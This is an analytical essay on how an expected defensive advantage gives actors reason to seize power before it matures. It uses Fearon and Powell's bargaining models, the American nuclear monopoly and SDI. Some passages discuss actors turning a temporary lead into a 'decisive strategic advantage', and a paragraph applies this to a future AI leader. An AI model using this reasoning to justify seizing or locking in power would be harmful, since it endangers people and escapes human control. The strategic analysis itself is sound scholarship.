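# Racing to hold power before defensive technologies mature

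## Why a coming defensive advantage gives a reason to act now

Defense dominance means that holding territory, resources or an office is much easier than taking them. Scholars of war use the idea most, but it also applies wherever one party has a position and another wants it, such as between a government and the officers who might overthrow it, or between the owner of a computer network and the people trying to break in. The holder is the party that has the position now, and a challenger is a party that wants it.

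People can often see a strong defense coming before it works, because a missile shield takes years to build and a software repair takes time to reach every machine. The transitional window is the period between when actors expect a strong defense and when it works. It may be a challenger's last good chance to attack or a holder's last good chance to expand. The prospect of a world with very little conquest can therefore make the years beforehand more dangerous, and whoever comes out ahead in those years may stay ahead for a long time.

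### From expectation to race

Once a defense makes territory, resources and offices very hard to take by force, they rarely change hands that way. The division in place when the defense starts working therefore lasts, so it matters more than any earlier division. Actors who expect such a defense and care about the long-run division have a reason to improve their share before the defense arrives.

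The philosopher William MacAskill gives a general version of this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He wants to know whether anything people do this century could still affect the world in the very distant future, and lasting defense dominance is one of the ways he thinks it could. In such a world, he writes, the initial allocation of resources would become "disproportionately important", because it could persist indefinitely. Conquest has been one of the main ways in which one political order replaced another, and strong defenses would shut it off. No single ruler has to win for this to happen. A dozen holders, some of them weak, could each keep what they had at the start. (His leading example is remote: star systems, if they turn out to be easy to defend, would stay with whichever groups got them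 first.)

An event of this kind is a lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. By this definition, a ruler who could change course any day but never will has still locked something in. A locked-in feature can also keep changing. If a contest between the United States and China settles which of them leads the world, the lock-in happens when the contest ends, even if the winner goes on rewriting its laws for centuries. MacAskill admits that there is no sharp line between a lock-in and other events with lasting effects, since nobody can say exactly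 how much uncertainty has to disappear.

The claim that positions will stop changing hands is the weakest part of the argument. Castles and trenches favored defenders only until new weapons caught up. MacAskill replies that a civilization that had discovered nearly everything there is to discover would have no new weapons left to fear, but we are far from being able to check this. Still, actors can have a strong reason to race even if the defensive advantage is temporary. Suppose an actor values each year of control over a prize at nine-tenths of the value of the year before. About 88 percent of the prize's total value then comes from the first twenty years, so a defense that holds for twenty years and then fails gives nearly as strong a reason to hurry as one that holds forever. The actor also only has to believe that the defense will work, since the attack will already have happened by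 the time it proves not to.

### Two reasons to strike first

Scholars of international relations study this as the offense-defense balance. Robert Jervis (1978) gave the usual definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which says that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Geography and technology both shift the balance. Jervis cared about it because of the security dilemma, in which whatever one country does to protect itself tends to make its neighbors less safe, so they arm in turn. He argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, and eases further when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, since a country can then protect itself without seeming to prepare an invasion.

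This led to a general view that offensive advantage is dangerous and defensive advantage is safe. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes that view with a formal model of two states and some historical examples, and finds that more offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. The racing argument is a different objection, and it is compatible with everything Jervis wrote. A world in which defense is easy may be as peaceful as he thought, but the transition to that world is the problem.

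People often confuse preemptive and preventive action. Preemptive action is an attack that one side makes because it believes the other is about to attack. Preventive action is an attack or seizure that one side makes now because acting later will be harder.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) illustrates preemptive war with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division between two countries is safe from a surprise attack if the advantage of striking first is larger than their combined costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize. That advantage is a country's chance of winning if it attacks first minus its chance of winning if the other side does. If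 striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, peace is unstable unless the combined costs are at least 0.4.

Defense dominance makes that gap small, which removes the motive for preemptive attacks, but the prospect of an effective defense creates a motive for preventive ones. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and important than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

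### Why the holder cannot buy the challenger off

Any war is a puzzle because fighting destroys things, so both sides would do better with a deal. A holder that will be safe next year has a strong reason to avoid an attack this year. Why doesn't it pay the challenger not to attack?

The obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now. The holder can promise the challenger a generous share for years to come, perhaps sincerely, but once the new defense is in place next year, the challenger will have no way to enforce the promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same impasse between a rising and a declining state. Both would prefer a guarantee to a risky and destructive war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state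 became dominant.

This can happen even when neither side misunderstands the other. In Fearon's model, the two states agree about who is stronger, and each knows what the other wants. The declining state need not even expect an attack. It goes to war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. Even a defensive technology that never harms the challenger could create this fear, because it may leave the challenger with nothing to bargain with.

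In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, preemptive wars, and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. He also found it in earlier work on coups, civil wars and the design of government agencies. In each case, two parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a share permanently, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the share each could secure by force changes over time.

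According to Powell, peace breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the parties could each get by fighting, so it measures what peace saves.

### How fast is too fast

In the simplest case, a challenger who fights this year wins the whole prize with probability p. Next year the defense will be working, and from then on the probability will be q. Whoever wins keeps the prize for good. By fighting, the challenger loses the equivalent of c years of the prize. Each year of the prize is worth δ times as much as the year before it, where δ is the discount factor, a little below 1. Holding the prize forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) years of the prize today.

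If the challenger fights now, it can expect p/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the most the holder can give it this year is the entire prize for the year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the holder will offer just enough to make a fight pointless at the new odds. That is worth q/(1 − δ) − c, and the challenger has to discount it by a year. So the challenger fights if

p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) − c],

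which rearranges to

δ(p − q)/(1 − δ) > (1 − p) + c(1 − δ).

The left side is what the challenger loses by waiting, which is the fall in its chances summed over all later years. The right side is what it can gain by waiting, which is the share of this year's prize above its present odds, plus a small saving from delaying the cost of a fight by a year. When the loss is larger, no offer can persuade the challenger to wait. Fearon derived this condition in a slightly different setup. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) uses it in a model of trade wars, where it appears as the minimum cost of fighting that keeps a declining power at peace.

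Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the future stream is worth ten years of the prize. Suppose also that the challenger has an even chance today (p = 0.5) and that a fight costs one year's worth of the prize (c = 1). If the defense arrives all at once and cuts the challenger's chance to 0.1, the left side is 3.6, well above the right side's 0.6, so the challenger fights. A fight today is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Waiting is worth only 1, even if the holder gives up all of this year's prize, because a later fight at odds of 0.1 would gain the challenger only as much as it cost, and the holder would then have no need to offer anything. To prevent a fight today, the holder would have to give the challenger four years' worth of the prize this year, when only one year's worth is available.

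If the same fall is spread over ten years, at 0.04 a year, the left side is 0.36, which is less than 0.6, so a bargain can hold. The holder gives the challenger 76 percent of the prize in the first year, 72 percent in the second, and so on down to 40 percent in the tenth, after which it gives nothing. The challenger ends up as excluded as before, but each year the holder has enough to compensate it for that year's loss of power.

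So a weak defense that arrives suddenly can be more dangerous than a strong one that arrives slowly. With these numbers, a challenger with even odds can tolerate a fall of just under seven percentage points a year, so the forty-point fall has to take at least six years to avoid a fight. A ten-point fall is enough to start one if it comes in a single year (0.9 against 0.6).

The result also holds under Powell's condition, which is more favorable to the challenger than Fearon's bargaining rules, where the holder makes every offer and keeps all the savings from peace. Powell considers the most that the holder could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win by fighting next year. If the holder would also lose one year's worth of the prize in a fight, its best promise in the sudden case is worth 2.8 instead of 1. The challenger still prefers the 4 it can get by attacking.

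The holder can avoid this problem by limiting its own new strength or sharing it. Fearon points to the old practice of "compensation" in European diplomacy, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Liu and Wen describe another remedy, in which the rising power deliberately keeps the prize small so that it is less worth fighting over. They also cite work by Schram in which a declining power uses low-level conflict to slow the shift.

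Defense dominance can solve the commitment problem it creates if the defense protects everybody. Suppose the prize is land, and the holder gives the challenger 40 percent of it before the defense arrives. The holder cannot take that land back later, because the defense will protect the challenger's share too. In the example, keeping 40 percent permanently is worth 4 to the challenger, the same as fighting. The commitment problem is worst when the defense protects only the holder, or when the prize cannot be divided, as with a presidency. Powell observes that the parties could still draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a fight and none of the damage. This fails because the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

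I would not rely on the exact figures, and both models simplify real governments. Each treats a state as one person with one set of aims and assumes that the winner of a fight keeps the prize forever. Fearon is cautious about how often the mechanism causes a war on its own. In 1914, German leaders' fear of growing Russian power made them more willing to risk a general war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that the preventive logic probably acted together with other causes.

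### Three kinds of racer

The challenger in the example wants something that somebody else has, and it expects the defense to put that thing out of reach. It therefore sees only a choice between attacking now and never getting it. A share that it could defend for itself would remove this motive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds the same motive among the rivals of a state close to building AI far more capable than any person.

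A holder may race too, even though the defense will make it safer, because it stands to lose the chance to grow. It will be left with whatever it holds when the defense starts working, so it has a reason to take weakly held territory, unclaimed resources or extra legal powers first. When nobody owns the target yet, the holder is seeking a first-mover advantage, which is what an actor gains by acting before its rivals. Fearon's bargaining model fits this case badly because something unclaimed has no owner to make an offer. The likely result is a rush of claims, with fighting only if the claims conflict.

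People who hold power can also start securing it long before anyone has a permanent defense. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. Through a series of such modest extensions, their rule may never end.

The last kind of racer is a leader whose advantage ends once its rivals can defend themselves. It can overpower them today, but in a few years its superior forces will be of little use against their new defenses. It may be tempted to turn its temporary lead into a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to get its way against all other actors and keep that position.

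A yearly decline that a challenger with even odds would tolerate can make a leader attack. If the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over ten years, it loses the same 0.04 a year as before, so the left side of the condition is again 0.36. But the right side is now only 0.2, so the leader attacks. It could already win nearly everything, so its rivals have almost nothing extra to offer it for waiting. To keep the peace, they would have to spread the decline over eighteen years.

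### Why not wait for the defense?

The main objection to this argument is that an actor who wants only safety should welcome the defense and wait for it. Such an actor doesn't want to take anyone else's position, so it loses nothing when those positions become harder to take. Attacking would do it great harm and gain it something it doesn't want. The race never starts if most governments are like this most of the time.

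The objection would settle the matter if everyone got the defense at the same time and knew each other's aims. But one side often gets it first, and a country with the defense can threaten its neighbors with less fear of retaliation. Even a neighbor that cares only about its own safety then has a reason to act before the defense is ready.

Safety from invasion may also not be enough, because an actor that is secure at home can still fear the terms it will have to accept. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States next, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain. In Fearon's account, the war aimed to prevent that.

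It is also hard to know who wants only safety. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes reassurance harder. When defense is the sensible choice for every state, greedy states buy it as readily as peaceful ones, so buying it reveals nothing about a state's motives. A peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. If it won't, its rivals may seize what they can before defenses mature, for fear that it will do so first. Several actors who all wanted to be left alone could then end up racing each other.

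### The case for building defenses anyway

Waiting also hurts people who dislike the status quo, because defensive technologies preserve it, whatever it is. Making an AI system hard to manipulate keeps criminals from misusing it, but it would also keep dissidents from disabling the AI that a dictator uses to watch them. People living under that dictator therefore have a reason to act before his position becomes unassailable.

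Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known case for building defenses anyway. He calls his program d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up technologies that help with protection more than with attack, such as clean indoor air, open-source vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by the rule of the strongest. Somebody may also offer to protect everyone else and then stay in power permanently. A world that favors offense can therefore also end in lock-in, so refusing to build defenses would not keep the future open.

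Buterin also has a partial answer to the worry about the status quo. He cites Switzerland and Zomia, the Asian highlands whose peoples long lived outside any state, as models of good defense, and contrasts them with the lords and castles of the Middle Ages. A castle is about as defensive as a technology can be, but it protected the lord, and the peasants outside had nothing like it. Buterin's program depends on defenses that ordinary people can own, and it is much less attractive if the first defenses go to whoever is already in charge.

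Accelerating a defense is harder to reconcile with Fearon and Powell's models. It shortens the transitional window, which leaves less time for an attack, but it also compresses the same shift in power into fewer years, and in their models such rapid shifts make bargains fail. An accelerated defense is safest where both sides get it at about the same time, because then neither has to trust the other's promises for long.

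## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1955

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build some eventually and knew that a war between the two would then become far more dangerous. The American advantage would therefore end once the Soviet Union could defend itself. Over the next decade a number of Americans, some in senior posts, wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both decided against it.

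### How an arsenal protects a state

An atomic bomb protects its owner through the threat of revenge, though it cannot stop an army or shoot down a bomber. If a state can still destroy its attacker's cities after absorbing an attack, almost no conqueror would accept such destruction to conquer that state, and the result is defense dominance.

This protection depends on enough weapons surviving the first blow. A few bombs at known airfields offer little safety because a surprise attack could destroy them, and their presence may even encourage such an attack. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, therefore ended the American monopoly but did not close the window. Ten months later, the Soviet Union could still reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships. The window kept closing for years as the Soviet Union built more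 bombs and better means of delivering them.

American threats lost force as the Soviet Union built its own nuclear arsenal. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, an essay on the policy of answering local aggression with atomic weapons, argues that such a threat is a sure deterrent only when the country making it has a monopoly or vast superiority. A secure Soviet arsenal would protect Soviet rule at home and probably Soviet control of Eastern Europe, because any attempt to free those countries by force could end in nuclear war.

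### Who wanted to strike

*Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who made the case for a preventive war on Stalin during the monopoly. Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to start with an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy or face war. He said afterwards that he had expected Stalin to give way, but admitted that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, was blunter. According to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary of him, he asked why anyone willing to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow would not do it today.

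The Army historian Gentile (2000) shows in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea also had support inside the armed forces. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued in the report that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction. He wrote that destroying the force before the enemy could use it was "defensive action and not aggression". This reasoning erases the difference between preemptive and preventive war, because it treats a rival's weapons production as an attack already under way.

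A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini took nearly the same view. In December 1947 it urged the country to redefine aggression and to be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House with those paragraphs in brackets. They told Truman that such a change was a political decision for him to make, and he never made it.

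The most public appeals for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, just after the Korean War began. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the country should be willing to use any means to secure peace, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile warns against overstating the role of deterrence in those years. He finds that the war plans of 1945–1950 aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and that a first strike suited those plans well.

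### What the bombs could do

The US government kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret for decades. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are much less certain. They are outside estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by an Indian disarmament coalition.

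| Year | US weapons | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,879.99 | 200 |

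The United States had very few bombs during the years when the Soviet Union had none. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for seven, none of them fully assembled. In 1948 it had 50, still fewer than the 70 urban areas on the military's target list.

In May 1949 a committee of six Army, Navy and Air Force officers reported to the Joint Chiefs on the likely effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The attack was planned to take about 30 days, in a war started by the Soviet Union. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target, since their instructions left the chances of delivery to a separate study. On that generous assumption, they expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with the worst damage to oil refining.

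The committee did not expect atomic bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most of the population and make people more willing to fight. It also thought the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. The committee still wanted an early atomic attack if war came, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

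The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they thought that so much damage in so short a time would slow Soviet recovery, and they regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion. That caution is fair, since nobody had good evidence about how Soviet citizens would react. The military conclusion was better supported. A surprise attack might have caught more of the Soviet air force on the ground, but a large Soviet army would still have been within reach of Western Europe. In their next emergency war plan, the planners assumed that the bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union.

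### NSC 68 and the choice to build up

The Soviet test came months or even years earlier than most American forecasts. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that a team led by Paul Nitze, a State Department official, reviewed national strategy from February to April 1950. The team produced *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper that compared four options: continuing current policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up military, political and economic strength.

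NSC 68 concludes that within four or five years the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. Nitze's team gave 1954 as the year disaster might come if policy did not change.

It rejected war anyway. Its first reason, which closely matched the findings of Harmon's committee, was that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. A long war would follow and destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect in Western Europe. The team also thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people abroad would doubt the war was just. The victors would then struggle to build a decent international order. The paper allowed one exception, for preemptive action against an attack that was already on its way or about to begin.

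The paper also rules out an atomic ultimatum, noting that the United States was not prepared to use its superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into an agreement. A bargain in which both sides gave up atomic weapons looked no better. The United States would lose its main advantage while the Soviet Union kept its larger army, which it might then use against Western Europe. If it did, the United States would have to rebuild its bombs during the war. The two countries had a serious commitment problem, but peace survived because a war would have been so destructive (in the terms of Powell's condition, the bargaining surplus was large).

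NSC 68 recommended the build-up, which was intended to delay the danger date and leave time for the Soviet system to change from within. Truman delayed the build-up until the Korean War started, and the defense budget then roughly tripled.

*A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg's article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954, is the best-known account of how the closing window affected policy. He argues that officials thought a great deal about when a confrontation would be safest. In late 1950 they believed that the United States was too weak for a general war, which gave them a reason to avoid widening the war in Korea until rearmament took effect. Once it did, they became more willing to take risks. Secretary of State Dean Acheson might have wanted a much harder line, but rearmament took two years to transform the balance, and by then the Truman administration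 was nearing its end.

Trachtenberg's account makes it hard to call these years a simple success for deterrence or good sense. Much of the caution of 1950 and 1951 came from a belief that the United States would soon be stronger, and some of the people who urged patience wanted to use that strength to push Soviet power back. He shows that the shifting balance affected when the United States took risks, but it is harder to show that Truman would have gone to war if the new forces had been ready earlier.

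### Eisenhower reconsiders

The American arsenal was much larger when Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and he took the argument for preventive war seriously. In a September 1953 memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he worried that an endless arms race would drive the country into war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". That autumn, when his advisers discussed a flat ban on using force aggressively against Soviet-bloc territory, he said he would prefer to remove the paragraph containing it. But he agreed to give up "rollback", the policy of pushing the Soviet Union out of the territory it controlled.

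The issue came up again a year later. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954), Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned on November 24, 1954, that the country had only a limited time to reach an accommodation with the Communists. He said the Chiefs could guarantee success, even in a full-scale war, only until the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. If the United States merely reacted to Soviet moves, he expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960.

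Dulles agreed that the coming nuclear balance was a danger, and asked how the United States could prevent it without going to war. Moves in Indochina or even China would not slow the Soviet program, which the United States could stop only inside Russia. Dulles guessed that the Chiefs really wanted an ultimatum, perhaps a deadline for restoring freedom to Czechoslovakia. Radford did not take up the suggestion and talked about French policy in North Africa instead. Eisenhower, losing patience, asked where and how American policy was supposed to become more dynamic. Everyone in the meeting could see that the American advantage was ending, but nobody proposed the war that might have preserved it.

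In December, the National Security Council (1954) considered a draft policy that answered Dulles's question. According to the draft, only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power, and starting such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. Under the proposed policy, the United States and these allies would reject preventive war and any act meant to provoke war. The draft also included a prediction that each side might soon deter the other from starting a general war.

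### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs best explains the first few years. In 1947 the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union from the air, whatever Truman thought of the idea. The shortage does not explain 1954, when the stockpile had grown to 1,703 weapons and Radford was promising success. The policy stayed the same, so something else must have been holding the government back.

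Western Europe was exposed for much longer. At first the danger was a Soviet invasion, and by 1954 the Soviet Union could also devastate America's allies with nuclear weapons and do serious damage to the United States. Those allies had some control over whether the United States struck first, since American bombers relied on bases in their countries. By the time the United States had the means to win quickly, the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so there may never have been a year in which a first strike offered a quick victory without heavy losses.

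Moral objections are harder to weigh, because the people who raised them nearly always had practical objections as well. The moral objections were probably sincere. Officials who were prepared to kill millions in retaliation still thought it wrong to attack first, and Anderson lost his post for publicly advocating it. But these objections were also partly practical, since a government that shocked its own citizens and allies would have found a long war harder to fight.

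The last explanation is doubt about what would follow victory. The United States would have had to govern or rebuild a ruined country, and perhaps a ruined Europe as well. Many officials also thought they could get what they wanted by waiting. At the November 1954 meeting, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson argued for putting off another world war until the "seeds of decay" in Communism had their effect. The Soviet Union did collapse from within in 1991, when its nuclear arsenal still protected it from conquest but could not keep its citizens and republics loyal.

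The case offers only limited reassurance about a future lead in AI, because several of these restraints would disappear for a leader with a far more capable weapon. If the weapon could disarm every rival within hours, the leader would not need to worry about a shortage of bombs or an army overrunning its allies. If it killed few people, the moral objection would be weaker, though many would still object to conquest. If it could also help govern the defeated country, victory would look less like a burden. The leader could still wait for the rival to change, but that would be a poor alternative if the rival could use similar technology to prevent change at home. Such a leader might have little reason for restraint except the belief that starting a war is wrong, whereas Truman and Eisenhower always had other reasons as well.

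## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the danger of a half-built shield

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither could hope to destroy enough of the other's in a surprise attack to avoid ruinous retaliation. The two governments had agreed to preserve this condition, which strategists call mutual vulnerability, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed to escape it and asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its designers hoped to shoot down missiles in flight, partly from space.

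Many analysts of the time were most afraid of the years when SDI would be only partly built, because a shield might then stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike but not a full attack. They could accept mutual vulnerability, which had kept the peace so far, and two perfect shields, which might keep it too.

### Why a partial shield can be worse than none

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike leaves the victim 300 to fire back. Only one side has a shield, which stops a fixed number of warheads in any attack. The table shows how many warheads would hit the shielded side.

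| Warheads the shield stops | Hits if the shielded side strikes first | Hits if its rival strikes first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 250 | 50 | 750 | 700 |
| 300 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a shield, a government that strikes first still suffers 300 hits, while one that waits might suffer 1,000. Either would destroy the country, so the difference hardly matters. A shield that stops 250 reduces those numbers to 50 and 750. Fifty hits would still kill millions of people, yet a leader who thought war was coming anyway might decide that the country could survive 50 but not 750. A shield that stops 1,000 keeps the country safe whoever strikes first, so its leaders no longer need to attack to protect it.

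The partial shield makes striking first look bearable, although a first strike still avoids the same number of hits, 700 in each of the first three rows. The temptation to strike first is greatest when the shield stops 300 warheads, because it then blocks all retaliation but still leaves the country open to 700 hits if it waits. Every improvement after that reduces the number of hits the country would take by waiting.

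The unshielded side can make the same calculation. If it waits and its rival attacks, it suffers 1,000 hits and lands only 50 in return. If it strikes first, it suffers 300 and lands 750. It might strike preemptively in a crisis, or preventively years earlier, before the shield works. A complete shield on only one side would not reassure it, because the shield's owner could threaten it without risk.

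### Reagan's caveat and the Soviet reading

Reagan saw part of the problem from the start. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), the passage of his speech that launched the program, he admitted that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy" and said nobody wanted that. The rest of the speech did little to prevent that impression. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) points out that about 80 percent of the address dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union.

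The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied in *Pravda* four days later. He said that the plan might look defensive to a layman, but that the United States was also building up its offensive forces, and that the combination would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. He called it a bid to disarm his country. This is the situation in the second row of the table. Andropov could worry about it without believing that Reagan wanted a war. Americans worried about a Soviet shield for the same reason. In a 1987 speech, Reagan praised the members of Congress who had backed SDI for understanding how dangerous it would be if only the Soviet Union had a defense.

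The program also hindered arms reductions. In February 1985 Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called SDI and deep cuts "both articles of faith with the President" in a private note he dictated, which is printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's diplomacy. Dam did not think the administration had worked out how to pursue both. Soviet officials argued that it couldn't pursue both, because they would have to build more intercontinental missiles if SDI went ahead.

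### Nitze's two tests

Paul Nitze, who had led the NSC 68 team 35 years earlier and now advised Reagan on arms control, thought harder about the transition than any other official. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, he wanted to connect Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear weapons to a more achievable shift from offense to defense. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, he set out three phases. For ten years the superpowers would make radical cuts in their offensive weapons. In a transition period, they would then rely more and more on non-nuclear defenses. Finally, they might eliminate nuclear weapons.

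Nitze said that a defense should pass two tests before anyone deployed it. A later chapter of the same book, *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, quotes them as "survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin". A shield is survivable if an enemy cannot knock it out at the start of a war. If the enemy can, the shield becomes an attractive first target, and its owner has to worry about losing it in the opening minutes. A shield is cost-effective at the margin if stopping one more warhead costs less than adding one. If adding warheads is cheaper, the rival will build more of them, and both sides will spend a great deal without improving their positions.

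These are sensible tests, but a shield could pass both and still be dangerous. If only one side had it, passing the second test would make matters worse for the other side, because it could no longer afford to build enough weapons to retaliate effectively. In the same speech, Nitze warned that the wrong mix of offensive and defensive weapons could give one side a reason to strike first in a crisis, and he wanted the two governments to manage the change together.

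### The offer to share

Reagan's simpler answer was to give the Soviet Union the technology. He first raised the idea within days of the 1983 speech and repeated it to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, when they met in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record of the Reykjavik talks, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines with his country, and that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not be shared.

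Reagan was probably sincere in offering to share the shield, but he would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could have a working one, and he could not bind later presidents and Congresses to his promise. Once the United States had a shield, the Soviet Union would have been in a poor position to insist on getting it. This is an almost pure case of the commitment problem. Sharing was also technically risky, because anyone given the plans would learn how to get past the shield, so its owner had good reason to hold something back.

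Gorbachev instead wanted both sides to immediately confine work on space-based defenses to the laboratory for ten years, during which they would eliminate their long-range nuclear weapons. Reagan refused because he thought this would kill SDI. The two men had come close to the largest disarmament agreement in history, but the meeting ended without one because they could not agree on limits for a defense that had not yet been built.

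### What the RAND studies calculated

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military, spent several years working with two colleagues to measure the danger. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) applied their approach to the forces of the day. The approach compares what a country would lose by striking first with what it would lose by waiting and being struck first. The closer the two losses are, the less reason either side has to strike first. In the example above, a country that strikes first loses 30 percent as much as one that waits when there is no shield, and about 7 percent as much when the shield stops 250 warheads.

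They did not find the existing American and Soviet forces unduly unstable. They also found that cutting the number of warheads would do little good by itself and might do harm, because stability depends more on what kinds of weapons each side has and where it keeps them. A hundred warheads on submarines at sea are much harder to destroy than a hundred in silos at known locations.

Two of Kent's other reports dealt directly with missile defense. The more hopeful, *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (Kent and DeValk, 1986), considered only ballistic missiles and assumed that the superpowers would add defenses to the missile forces they already had. It concluded that if the defenses were highly survivable, the United States could reach Reagan's goal without passing through a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first. A stable transition became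 less likely if the defenses were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept building weapons that could destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos, without doing more to protect their own.

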